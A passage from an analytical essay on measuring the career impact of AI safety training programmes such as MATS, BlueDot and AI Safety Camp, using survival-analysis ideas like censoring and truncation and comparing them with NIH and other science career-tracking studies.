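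BlueDot's 36% is lower than the MATS figure, but it is calculated much more strictly. The denominator includes everyone offered a place, even if they stopped attending, and BlueDot counts anyone it couldn't trace as having left or never entered the field. The 36% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, provided BlueDot correctly classified the people it did find.

BlueDot also tried to estimate how many of these careers it had caused. The number of people in the field had risen by 105. Of these, 85 had said on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no such interest. BlueDot credits the course with most of those 20, about 6% of the class.

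The cost per person depends heavily on who is counted. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is £1,200 for each person now in the field, but £7,500 for each of the 20.

Neither number is a reliable estimate of the effect. Applicants have a reason to sound committed, so some of the 85 may have been much less committed than they claimed, and the course may have persuaded them. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and made many people think about AI for the first time, and some of the 20 might have entered the field for that reason alone.

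In January 2024, Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research published a similar outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into teams for short research projects. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, but Holton carried out the investigation independently and the report includes estimates unflattering to the camp.

Holton and Yagudin first surveyed the camp's 249 participants and got only 24 replies. Four respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The share among all participants could be anywhere from 1.6%, if the camp was pivotal for none of the nonrespondents, to 92%, if it was pivotal for all of them. With a response rate of 10%, the survey provides almost no information about the typical participant.

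Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were long enough ago for later work to have appeared. They counted someone as a new researcher if the person had no publications before the camp and at least one related to AI or AI safety afterwards, excluding the camp project and anything that followed from it. Twenty-one people qualified. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related area, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction. From this they estimated that 5–10% of participants become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, and gave this range a 70% chance of being right.

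The drop from 21 to eight depends on reading people's histories and guessing what they would have done otherwise. The guesses are sensible, but another evaluator might have arrived at four or 15. The method also misses anyone who went into policy or operations, or whose employer doesn't publish. At 5–10%, each new researcher costs the camp between $6,000 and $60,000. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the camp's future budget, which the organisers put at $60,000 to $300,000 a year.

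The survey's 17% is about twice the 8% from looking people up. The survey figure reflects what participants believed about themselves, while the other reflects what an outsider inferred from their publications, and the two cover different camps. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if people who benefited were more likely to reply to the survey.

Kairos (2026) also started from all its programme data, but published only the number of successes. It found around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. Kairos calls this figure conservative, with some justification, since staff confirmed each case, only organisations that met a fairly high bar counted, and anyone the search missed would raise the total. So 80 is a reasonable minimum for the number of people who got such jobs.

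Kairos's count of 80 can't be turned into a success rate because Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for. With 1,000 past participants the rate would be 8%, and with 2,000 it would be 4%. Kairos believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80, partly because many had dealt with no other AI safety programme. That lack of contact is some evidence for Kairos's influence, but these people could also have found the field through friends, books or the news.

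| Participants | When checked | People covered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four MATS programmes | First half of 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% doing alignment research |
| MATS spring 2024 extension | Late 2024 | 36 | 61% full time in AI safety |
| BlueDot 2022 course | Early 2024 | All 342 offered a place | 36% roughly full time in AI safety |
| AI Safety Camps 4–6 (Holton and Yagudin) | By January 2024 | 101 | 21% newly published |
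| Nine fellowships, from LinkedIn | 2025 | 647, a third to a half of alumni | About 80% in AI safety |
| Kairos programmes | 2026 | Not given | About 80 people in full-time roles |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking programmes, because the definitions differ and the programmes start with very different people. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or one in 18, while BlueDot accepted three quarters of the people who applied in 2022. A programme as selective as MATS should have a higher placement rate than an introductory course, even if it teaches its participants nothing.

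### Publications at MATS

MATS's tracker of its fellows' publications can be used to estimate how much of a gap between cohorts comes only from differences in time to publish. In cohort 6.0, 26 of the 42 fellows had published after about two years (a raw rate of 62%), compared with 12 of the 87 in cohort 9.0 after about six months (14%).

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* puts the decline down mostly to time, but doesn't calculate how much of the gap this explains. A rough calculation is easy. Suppose that fellows who haven't yet published do so at a constant hazard. After 24 months, 16 of the 42 fellows in 6.0 still had no publication, so the share expected to have published after six months is

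1 − (16/42)^(6/24) = 21%

The raw gap between the cohorts is 48 percentage points. Time accounts for about 41 of them, the difference between 62% and 21%. The rest is because the 9.0 cohort has 12 published fellows, fewer than the 19 this calculation predicts.

Even that small shortfall could be due to chance, because Cohort 6.0 is a sample of only 42 people and its results are consistent with a six-month figure anywhere from about 15% to 30%.

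Six months also seems too long. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, cohort 9.0 was due to run from 5 January to 27 March 2026. The analysis is dated 10 May, four months after the start and six weeks after the end. At four months, the same formula predicts 15%, or 13 fellows, and cohort 9.0 is one short of that.

Three other cohorts in the tracker can be compared in the same way. The follow-up times below are approximate and assume that winter cohorts start in January and summer cohorts in June. The last column shows the share that would have published at the pace of cohort 6.0.

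| Cohort | Months since start | Published | Share | Expected at 6.0's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 28 | 14 of 26 | 54% | 68% |
| 6.0 | 24 | 26 of 42 | 62% | 62% |
| 7.0 | 16 | 19 of 27 | 70% | 47% |
| 8.0 | 11 | 10 of 21 | 48% | 36% |
| 9.0 | 4 | 12 of 87 | 14% | 15% |

Cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 are ahead of the pace of 6.0, and the oldest cohort is behind it. The groups are small, so some of the differences are probably noise, but there is no sign of a decline. The comparison is imperfect because MATS counts anyone who stays for an extension under the later cohort. This had removed people from the older rows but not yet from 9.0.

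A constant hazard is too harsh on new cohorts because it implies that a fellow is as likely to publish in the second week as in the second year. Fellows first have to do the research, sometimes over a long extension, and then write the paper. Conference peer review usually takes several more months. The true hazard must therefore start close to zero and rise later.

If nobody publishes in the first three months and the hazard is constant after that, cohort 6.0 must have done all its publishing in 21 months to reach 62% by month 24. The expected share falls from 21% to 13% at six months, and from 15% to under 5% at four months, which is four fellows out of 87. Cohort 9.0 has 12 published fellows, so it would be well ahead of expectation.

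The three-month delay is invented, and some fellows may arrive with a nearly finished project. But a reader can't tell from these totals whether the newest cohort is doing better or worse than its predecessors, because a different and equally reasonable assumption about delay reverses the answer.

MATS could settle this fairly easily, since papers have dates. It would need to count how many fellows in 6.0 had published by month four and compare that number directly with the figure for 9.0. Because both cohorts would be the same age, MATS would not need to model the hazard.

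Mentors' ratings are also evidence about whether later fellows were weaker. On a ten-point scale, mentors gave cohort 6.0 an average of 7.2 and cohort 9.0 an average of 7.5. The mentors were not all the same people and may have marked differently, so the ratings can't establish an improvement, but they fit better with later fellows having had less time than with a fall in quality.

### What programmes leave out

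MATS publishes more about its results than most programmes do. In 2026 an evaluation specialist checked what 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR, ARENA, LASR Labs and AI Safety Camp, disclose about their results. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, not even a follow-up of rejected applicants. Those that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. None had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claim, two set out the limitations of their method next to the headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

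Several of the most impressive figures were published with the least supporting information. LASR Labs reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European AI policy fellowship, gives a figure of 70% in an appeal for donations, but includes the count (58 of 83). BlueDot claims that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it checked. Its earlier study of the 2022 course was more transparent, showing who was counted and how.

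The lack of response rates is a serious omission because readers can't calculate even the simple bounds without them. If 90% of LASR's alumni responded, its 90% figure would put the true share between 81% and 91%, which would be strong evidence that nearly everybody stays in the field. If 40% responded, the range would be 36% to 96%, which would be compatible with most people leaving.

In reply to the audit, a MATS representative said that the lack of a public evaluation doesn't mean nobody has evaluated the programme. Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but hasn't published them. This is a fair response to the concern that the main funder is giving money without checking the programme's impact, but it doesn't help a smaller donor, an applicant choosing between programmes, or anyone who wants to check the reasoning.

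He also argued that a funder's own evaluation might be better than an independent one, since few professional evaluators have the expertise to judge safety research. That seems right for assessing the value of the research. It is much less convincing for calculating a placement rate, which mainly requires finding people and applying a definition consistently.

MATS mainly wants to get talented people into AI safety sooner, and accepts that many of them would have entered eventually. If so, the restricted mean would suit its aim better than a headcount. The 2024 survey has some evidence about speed, but it covers only publications and relies on alumni's own opinions. Ten percent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the published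 total combines these two answers, which cover a very wide range of beliefs.

AI Safety Camp is the only one of the 17 programmes that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The MATS representative suggested that the camp did so because it had trouble raising money, and that a well-funded programme has little reason to seek criticism. If that is correct, funders will have to ask for more disclosure to get it.

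ML4Good, which was not one of the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to estimate the outcomes of people who didn't reply, and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before sending the alumni survey. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will aim to include one for its next cohort.

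## What goes wrong when only those who arrived are studied?

A programme can follow its alumni and count how many reach the field. A funder can also work backwards, by finding people who already do good work in the field and asking what brought them there. Working backwards is faster when the outcome is rare. If one in 500 members of university groups became an alignment researcher, an evaluator would have to follow 5,000 members for years to find ten, whereas finding and interviewing ten current researchers takes a week.

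Such a survey includes only people who are currently in the alignment field. It misses those who are still trying to enter it, gave up, or entered and later left, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

### The Coefficient Giving surveys

Coefficient Giving has run two large surveys of this kind. In autumn 2020, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited 242 people to complete a questionnaire that took about three hours, and 217 did. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, says that advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and other fields recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. Choosing whom to invite this way could have distorted the results a lot. Non-response can't have had much effect, because 90% of those invited responded.

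In its most open question, Open Philanthropy asked respondents for the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do, and received 867 answers. About 62% named neither a particular person nor anything on the funder's list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups. These answers included a supportive family and medical school.

The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Bergal reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Among their top four influences, 25% of respondents named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named the effective altruism movement's EA Global conferences, 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author on AI risk, and six people (2%) named MATS. Sixty per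 cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

A survey like this can find influences that no programme would trace. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, once applied unsuccessfully to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He lists the application among his most significant influences because it introduced him to ideas he still uses. The organisation's records would show only that it rejected him. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat.

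The 2020 survey revealed no important influence that the funder had overlooked, though it could have. The closest was Wait But Why, a popular blog that mattered to only a few respondents.

Bergal defends relying on the surveys on the grounds that many people in the field trace their careers to deliberate efforts, even though one might expect careers to be too chaotic for anyone to steer. Rose adds that people of this kind are rare, so the respondents were a substantial fraction of them, and even something only five respondents mention is worth knowing about. Rose also describes the survey as one input among many, and Bergal warns that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and that the respondents knew which funder was asking.

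That last problem may be large. Open Philanthropy came first or second when the 2020 respondents chose from a list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. The 2023 percentages come from free answers, which are safer, though respondents who know who is funding the survey may still have that funder's projects in mind.

A funder would also like to know what share of university group members enter the field, but the survey gives the share of people in the field who credit a group. The 82 respondents who did so would be 4% of members if the groups had reached 2,000 people, and 0.4% if they had reached 20,000. Even the share of members who enter the field wouldn't show how many entered because of a group.

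Surveys of people who entered the field also miss almost any harm that field-building does. If a pushy organiser puts a talented student off AI safety for good, the survey won't include that student.

### Recent programmes and slow careers

Ana is still looking for a job, so she is a censored record in her programme's data and doesn't appear at all in a survey of people in the field. This is **right truncation**. Someone influenced at time *x* can appear in a survey at time *T* only if the lag between influence and arrival was at most *T* − *x*. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of estimating the time from first symptoms to death using only patients who have already died, a sample that contains too many short times.

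Suppose two programmes each bring 40 people into the field, ten a year for the four years after the programme ends. The old programme ended four years before the survey, and the new one ended a year before it.

| | Old programme | New programme |
|---|---|---|
| People who will ever enter | 40 | 40 |
| In the field at the time of the survey | 40 | 10 |
| Their average lag | 2 years | 6 months |

The programmes are equally effective, but the old one looks four times as productive and the new one four times as fast.

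To correct this, let *f* be the density of lags among everyone who will eventually arrive, and *F*(*w*) the share of them who arrive within a time *w*. A naive analysis gives each observed person the likelihood *f*(lag). *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* shows why this is wrong when only completed cases reach the database. The correct contribution is

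*f*(lag) / *F*(*T* − *x*)

because the person could be in the data only if their lag fit into the time available. In the example, *F* is 1/4 at one year, so each of the new programme's ten entrants stands for four, and the estimated total is 40.

The difficulty is knowing *F*. Researchers studying AIDS caused by blood transfusions had this problem in the 1980s, since they could identify only patients who had already fallen ill. *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* describes how Lagakos and colleagues solved it by analysing the delays in reverse time. The share of people who arrive within one year is the share of those arriving within two years who took at most one, times the share of those arriving within three years who took at most two, and so on. For the old programme this is 10/20 × 20/30 × 30/40 = 1/4. As with the Kaplan-Meier method, each factor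 can use data from every programme old enough to supply it. The factors stop at the age of the oldest programme, so nobody can learn from these data how many people take longer than that.

A new programme's own entrants provide very little information about *F*. Suppose the hazard is constant and the data cover only entrants from a programme that ended twelve months ago. If their observed average lag is 5 months, the best estimate of the true average is 12 months. If it is 5.5 months, the estimate is 24 months, and at 6 months there is no finite estimate. A sample of ten people is too small to determine the average to within half a month.

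The analyst therefore has to borrow *F* from older programmes and assume that lags haven't changed. European HIV surveillance makes similar corrections for late reports, and *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay* explains that no method can allow for arbitrary changes in the delay without further assumptions. In alignment the lags may well have changed, since Kairos thinks its best participants now take months rather than years. If half of the new programme's eventual entrants arrive in the first year, its ten entrants imply a total of 20, which makes it only half as effective as the old one.

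An estimate of COVID-19's incubation period from early 2020 shows how large the error can be. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) estimated the period from 65 people who had left Wuhan. Correcting for truncation raised the average from 3.5 days to 4.7. It raised the estimated chance of an incubation period longer than 14 days much more, from 0.06% to 0.75%. For field-building, this means a survey is most likely to miss the slowest careers, such as those that go through a PhD.

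*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* points out that truncation matters most when numbers are growing, because many people were exposed too recently for a long delay to show. Suppose a programme has the same lags as before but doubles in size every year. Of every 15 people who enter the field this year, eight come from the newest class, four from the one before, then two, then one. Their average lag is 1.2 years, although the average for each class is 2 years.

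A reply to Bergal's post argues that most field-building is worthwhile even if little time remains before advanced AI arrives, because people often do useful work within a year of getting involved. Some clearly do, but in a fast-growing field, most people who had recently started doing useful work would have got there quickly even if the typical person took far longer.

The 2020 respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, on average. Rose infers that people often took two to four years to become visible to the funder's advisers, and thinks most of the influences in the 2020 survey date from 2015 to 2018. The 2023 survey mainly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022. MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so the 2% figure for respondents who named it is poor evidence about MATS even at that time, and almost no evidence about MATS now. Scaling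 the figure up to account for Rose's delay would also be wrong, because MATS fellows are usually much further along than students who have just heard of AI risk.

Comparisons between university groups have the same flaw. In 2020, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half the credit that respondents gave to groups. Rose cautions that these four were much older than some of the others, which started in 2016 or later.

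### People who left before anyone looked

The 2020 survey also over-represented people whose careers had come to look promising since mid-2017. Someone influenced at the start of 2012 would normally qualify only if their career took more than five years to look promising. This is **left truncation**, in which people whose event happened before observation began are missing. It makes the lags of old influences look too long, while right truncation makes those of recent ones look too short.

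Left truncation can also inflate estimates of how long people stay in the field. Suppose 100 people take alignment jobs in January 2022 and half have left by January 2024, when a funder compiles a list of everyone working in the field. Another ten leave during 2024. By January 2025, 40 of the 50 people on the list who started in 2022 have lasted three years, which looks like 80% retention, but the true figure is 40% because 100 people started.

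The remedy is to count people as at risk of leaving only from the date they come under observation. If someone joins the list after *a* years in the field and is still working in it after *t* years, they contribute *S*(*t*)/*S*(*a*) to the likelihood, where *S*(*x*) is the share of people who stay at least *x* years. The funder's data then show that 80% of those who stay two years also stay a third year. The data don't cover the first two years, when most of the departures happened. *Density ratio model for multiple types of survival data with empirical likelihood* (2025) describes methods for data with both left truncation, as here, and right censoring.

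### Time a fellow had to get through

People who receive a heart transplant must first survive the wait for a donor. An analyst who counts their survival from the day they joined the waiting list credits the transplant with the months they spent waiting. Epidemiologists call those months **immortal time**, because anyone who died during them never became a recipient.

A fellowship extension can gain false credit in the same way. Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 40 leave alignment within three months. Of the 60 who remain, 30 chosen at random start an extension that has no effect. A year later, 24 of those 30 are still in alignment, and so are 24 of the 30 who remained but had no extension. Comparing the extension fellows with all 70 others gives 80% against 34%, because the 70 include the 40 early leavers. The difference disappears if the comparison includes only people who were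 still in alignment at month three.

MATS's publication records have a related problem, because they list fellows who stay for an extension under the later cohort only. MATS calls its spring 2024 extension "5.1" and the previous one "4.1", so the rows for 6.1, 7.1 and 8.1 are almost certainly extensions too. The ".0" rows therefore exclude the fellows who stayed on.

The numbers fit this reading. The two rows for the seventh cohort add up to 73 people, compared with 76 mentor evaluations at MATS, and the two for the eighth add up to 96, compared with 106. The match is looser for the sixth, with 75 people and 95 evaluations, perhaps because more of its fellows returned for later programmes. By the eighth cohort, 78% of the 96 people had stayed for the extension, so the row labelled 8.0 describes only the 21 who hadn't.

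Adding the rows together gives a fairer comparison. The last column uses the same follow-up times and the same assumption of a constant hazard, but the hazard rate now comes from the whole sixth cohort.

| Cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, extension | Both | Expected at the sixth's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% | 81% |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% | 76% |
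| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% | 61% |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% | 48% |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | not yet separate | 14% | 21% |

The seventh and eighth cohorts still look better than the sixth, but the ninth looks worse than it did. The ninth's row includes fellows who will later stay on, so comparing it with the 6.0 row alone made it look too good. Twelve of the ninth cohort's 87 fellows had published by month four. At the pace of the whole sixth cohort, the expected number is about 18, compared with 13 at the pace of the 6.0 row. If we assume a three-month delay before anyone publishes, though, the expected number is only about six.

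The extension may explain some of the gap between 94% for 6.1 and 62% for 6.0, but the whole gap should not be attributed to it. Many fellows told MATS that the extension was the only part of the programme in which they produced work they could show to others. But in spring 2024 MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, based on mentors' endorsements, research plans and whether they had raised their own funding. Those people would probably have published more anyway. A paper finished before the extension began also counts towards the extension row.

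In the MATS alumni survey, all four respondents from the 5.1 extension had received funding after MATS, compared with five of the six from 5.0. But people had to secure funding before they could join the extension.

MATS could avoid most of this by keeping each fellow in their first cohort and recording any extension as a later event with its own date. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, about 80% of recent applicants for an extension got one, so the choice affects a large share of fellows.

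### What a founder's story can establish

Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", and he is in a good position to judge. The programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and he found several of Apollo's first members there. His account is good evidence that a short fellowship can lead to a new research organisation, and it explains how.

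One success story is very weak evidence about how often fellows found organisations as valuable as Apollo. MATS had trained 446 people by early 2026. If one fellow in 50 founds such an organisation, it is practically certain that at least one of the 446 would do so. If the rate is one in 400, the chance is still 67%. A funder who hears one such story should therefore favour the higher rate by odds of only about 1.5 to 1, even though that rate would produce eight times as many founders. Bergal also says that she partly cherry-picked her testimonials, so the reader would have heard a good story at either rate.

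Estimating how often an outcome occurs requires data on a whole cohort, including the people with nothing remarkable to report. MATS came closer to this with its spring 2024 extension. At least one of the 36 fellows (3%) had co-founded an organisation, Decode Research, within about five months. The true share could be higher, because MATS surveyed or interviewed only 18 of them. Its career percentages for the group also seem to come from those 18, in which case the 6% at technical safety organisations is one person rather than two.

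Stories also make it easy to count the same success several times. Hobbhahn credits a personal grant that let him do safety research without worrying about money, people in the San Francisco Bay Area who encouraged him to start Apollo, and the donors who provided its first capital. If any one of these had been missing, Apollo might not exist. But if each funder claims all of Apollo as its own result, their combined claims will be several times the actual result.

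## What has career tracking in other sciences found?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, keeps a register of the grants it awards. Researchers can use it to see which recipients of a training award in a given year had won a research grant ten years later, without surveying anyone. The usual milestone is the R01, a grant that typically lasts five years and that biomedical scientists generally need to run an independent laboratory. Alignment has no comparable record, so older training schemes in other sciences offer the best evidence on how long research careers take to develop and on the mistakes evaluators make when they time them.

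### From a training award to a first major grant

The NIH's K99/R00 award pays for up to two years of supervised postdoctoral work (the K99 phase) and, if the holder then finds a faculty job, up to three years of independent research (the R00 phase). Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*, followed about 2,700 people from the start of the R00 phase to their first R01 or similar grant. They divided these people into eight groups by gender, by whether they had changed institution, and by whether their new institution was among the 25 with the most NIH funding.

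Men who moved to a top-25 institution were the fastest group, with a median of 4.6 years to a major grant, and 84.6% eventually got one. Women who stayed at an institution outside the top 25 were the slowest, with a median of 7.4 years, and 60% got one. The gap matters because universities usually decide after six or seven years whether to give a scientist a permanent post.

These medians would be much less informative if they covered only people who won grants. Woitowich and colleagues almost certainly included people without a grant as censored records, since they drew survival curves and fitted a Cox model, though they don't say so outright. If they did, half of the whole group had a grant by 7.4 years. The register also doesn't show who has left science, so leavers stay in the denominator as people without a grant, which is the right treatment for estimating what share of the starting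 group succeeds.

Counting only from the R00 phase makes the scheme look more successful, because it leaves out K99 holders who never reached that phase. Of 3,456 people awarded a K99 by 2021, 78% had reached the R00 phase by the end of 2022. This may understate the eventual success rate, because 426 of the other 755 had received their K99 in 2020 or later and may still have been on their way. The remaining 329 had received theirs before 2020 and had definitely missed out. Assuming the average of 234 awards a year, they make up about 11% of pre-2020 awards, which implies a success rate of about 89%.

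The paper's abstract also gives 89%. Woitowich and colleagues told their reviewers that this figure came from a faulty calculation and replaced it with 81.8% in the results, but 89% seems about right for awards old enough to have a final outcome. If the fastest group lost 11% of its members in this way, and none of them won a major grant by another route, its 84.6% would fall to about 75% when counted from the K99.

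### Timing only the successes

The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of the NIH that funds cancer research, compared its K99 holders with applicants it had turned down and with holders of the F32, a fellowship for more junior postdocs. The two K99 groups date from 2007 to 2017 and the F32 group from 2005 to 2015. The NCI followed all three groups to 2022.

| Group | Applied for an NIH research grant | Won an R01 or equivalent | Years from PhD to first R01 or equivalent |
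|---|---|---|---|
| K99 holders | 89.8% | 65.6% | 10 |
| Rejected, but discussed by the review panel | 55.9% | 32.4% | 10 |
| Rejected without discussion | 47.7% | 18.6% | 11 |
| F32 holders | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10 |

The NCI concluded that the K99 makes people more likely to win an R01 but doesn't help them win it sooner. Some of the higher success rate may be due to selection rather than the award, since the panel chose the applicants it thought strongest. The conclusion about speed has a different problem, which is that the last column covers only people who won a grant, and K99 holders were twice as likely to have won one as applicants whom the panel discussed and rejected.

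If each of these two groups had 100 people, and half of the eventual winners in each got their grant within ten years of the PhD, 33 K99 holders would have one by year ten, compared with 16 rejected applicants. The share with a grant would pass 30% before year ten in the K99 group, but only near the end of follow-up in the rejected group.

Measuring time to success only among people who succeed can make the better programme look worse. Suppose programmes A and B each have 100 participants. In A, ten people win a grant in year three and nobody else ever does. In B, ten people win one in year three and another 30 in year seven. The average time among winners is three years for A and six for B, even though B has as many winners as A until year seven and four times as many afterwards. B's average is longer because it includes the 30 later winners, who would have won nothing in A.

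### Seven grants at Michigan

The same error produced an impressive headline result at the University of Michigan. *A Quasiexperimental Evaluation of a Clinical Research Training Program* (Samuels, Ianni and colleagues, 2023) studied the university's KL2 award, which gives junior medical faculty two years of mentoring and protected research time. It compared 43 KL2 scholars from 2005 to 2015 with about 200 Michigan colleagues who held other NIH career awards, matched on age, year of award and previous federal grants. KL2 participation was associated with a 49% shorter time to an R01 grant.

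Only seven of the 43 scholars had won an R01. Samuels and colleagues found no substantial difference between the groups in the chance of winning one, so the result depends entirely on the number of months.

They analysed the months with a **zero-inflated Poisson model**, which is meant for counts with many zeros. One standard use is the number of days on which people drink alcohol in a month. Some people never drink, and the model gives them their own share, π, while everyone else's count varies around an average of λ:

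Pr(*Y* = 0) = π + (1 − π)e^(−λ)

Pr(*Y* = *k*) = (1 − π)e^(−λ)λᵏ/*k*!, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The model records a scholar who has waited eight years without an R01 as having waited zero months. Zero is the correct count for a non-drinker's drinking days, but not for this scholar's wait. With a λ of 50 months, e^(−λ) is practically nil, so every zero goes into π, the share who never win, rather than being treated as an immediate win. The winners alone therefore determine λ. The model also takes no account of how long anyone has been observed, so a scholar from 2015 who hasn't yet had time to win counts the same as a scholar from 2005 who hasn't won.

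The estimate is −0.662 on the model's logarithmic scale, with a very wide 95% interval from −17.162 to 0.007. Converted into waiting times, the interval runs from practically no wait to a wait 0.7% longer than the comparison group's. No real programme could eliminate the wait for a grant, so the lower end mostly shows that seven winners are too few for this model.

Two details of the design could also make the KL2 look fast. It lasts two years, compared with four or five for the other awards, so its holders need new funding sooner. Also, in one description of the method, time is counted from a person's first K23 or K08, the two awards held by the comparison group. Some scholars received one of these after a KL2, and if their time was counted only from then, up to two years of waiting would be left out.

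A survival model would use all 43 scholars, treating the 36 without an R01 as censored, and the evaluator could then compare the share of each group with a grant after five or eight years. The estimate would still be imprecise. If the matched colleagues won R01s at the same 16% rate, about 33 of them had one. The standard error of the log hazard ratio would then be roughly √(1/7 + 1/33) = 0.42, so even if the model estimated no difference, the 95% confidence interval would run from less than half the colleagues' rate to more than double it.

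Samuels and colleagues concede that the effect could be "much smaller or even negligible", that their sample was small, and that they couldn't fully account for how much each person wanted a research career. They mention survival models on larger datasets as the alternative, and note that following everyone for the same length of time would have shrunk their sample. They still conclude that the programme "had a positive impact", which is a stronger claim than seven grants can support.

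They also report that all 29 scholars who had graduated since 2012 were still doing research in 2019. The programme's success rate was therefore 100% or 16%, depending on the milestone used.

### Staying funded

Lisa Hechtman and colleagues at the NIH followed 34,770 scientists who won their first major grant between 1991 and 2010, some of them for 25 years. Mike Lauer, then an NIH official, summarised the results in *Funding Longevity by Gender Among NIH-Supported Investigators* (2018). The team counted scientists as having dropped out after three consecutive years without NIH funding. Women made up only 31% of the scientists, but they kept their funding almost as long as men did. After 25 years, the estimated shares of women and men who had not dropped out differed by 3.5 percentage points.

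This definition delays results. A first grant typically lasts five years, so the typical scientist can't count as a dropout until year eight. The wait prevents a short gap between grants from counting as the end of a career, but a scientist who returns after four years still counts as having left for good.

Scientists who won their first grant more recently lost their funding sooner, which Lauer attributes to increased competition. Antman, Gorelik and colleagues found the same trend at the National Cancer Institute among people who received their first R01 between 1992 and 2011.

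### Papers instead of grants

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, offers its trainee specialists a master's degree or a shorter certificate in research methods. *A matched cohort examination of publication rates among clinical subspecialty fellows enrolled* (Ehlers, Cornelius and colleagues, 2019) paired 70 trainees who took one of these between 1999 and 2015 with 70 who didn't. The members of each pair had the same specialty and gender and were close in age and experience. The study measured the time from the start of specialist training to a person's 15th paper.

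Half of those who took a course had 15 papers within ten years. Only 30% of the others reached 15 papers within 15 years, so their median time to that number can't be calculated yet. In the matched comparison, the hazard ratio for reaching 15 papers was 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 5.8.

After five years, the median was eight papers for those who took a course and five for those who didn't. Course requirements may account for part of this gap, since the certificate requires students to submit a paper and the master's thesis is meant to be enough for two. The two groups had published similar amounts beforehand, but Ehlers and colleagues had no measure of how interested each person was in research, and people who sign up for a research course are probably keener than average.

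The paper also reports that the trained group took a median of eight years to reach a fifth paper. That can't be true if half the group had at least eight papers after five years, so this secondary figure must be wrong or based on a different way of counting papers.

About 60% of both groups took academic posts, so the courses made no visible difference to where people worked. The programme would look successful to a funder who wanted more papers, but not to one who wanted more academics.

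### Mathematicians at MSRI

The closest parallel to theoretical alignment research is the postdoctoral fellowship at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) in Berkeley, which brings in mathematicians, usually within five years of their PhD, to work with a mentor for one or two semesters. MSRI surveyed its 2004-2009 and 2009-2016 fellows, then hired an outside evaluator for the next group. McClain's *Evaluating MSRI's Postdoctoral Fellowship Program 2016-2023* reports replies from 154 of 220 fellows (70%).

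Web searches for new addresses raised that response rate. Invitations to 34 fellows bounced, and a search found new addresses for 32 of them, 24 of whom replied. The same search for people who had ignored two reminders added another 12 replies. Without these 36 people, the response rate would have been 54%, and those missing would have included many who had recently changed jobs.

Of the 154 respondents, 138 (90%) were still in academia, seven were not, and nine didn't answer the question. Without information about those nine and the 66 non-respondents, the share of all 220 fellows in academia could be anywhere from 63% to 97%. But McClain also gives the current type of institution for nearly all 220, and about 89% were at a US university or a foreign institution. A few of the foreign employers may not be universities, but this figure is close to the 90% among respondents, which suggests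 that non-respondents had not left academia in large numbers.

Among respondents with academic research jobs, 34% were in another temporary postdoc, much as some alignment fellows go on to a second fellowship. Older cohorts had a higher share in permanent or tenure-track posts.

Papers also took years to accumulate. Fellows from 2022–23, who had finished four to nine months earlier, reported an average of 0.9 papers from their work at MSRI. Those who had finished a year earlier averaged about two, and the 2016–17 cohort averaged four. The older fellows may have been more productive, or more generous in crediting MSRI. But if the newest cohort follows the same path, a count after six months would include less than a quarter of its eventual papers. A programme in alignment theory could easily look unproductive if measured that early.

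### Who goes missing from each kind of record

| Source | Example | Whom it covers | Who goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
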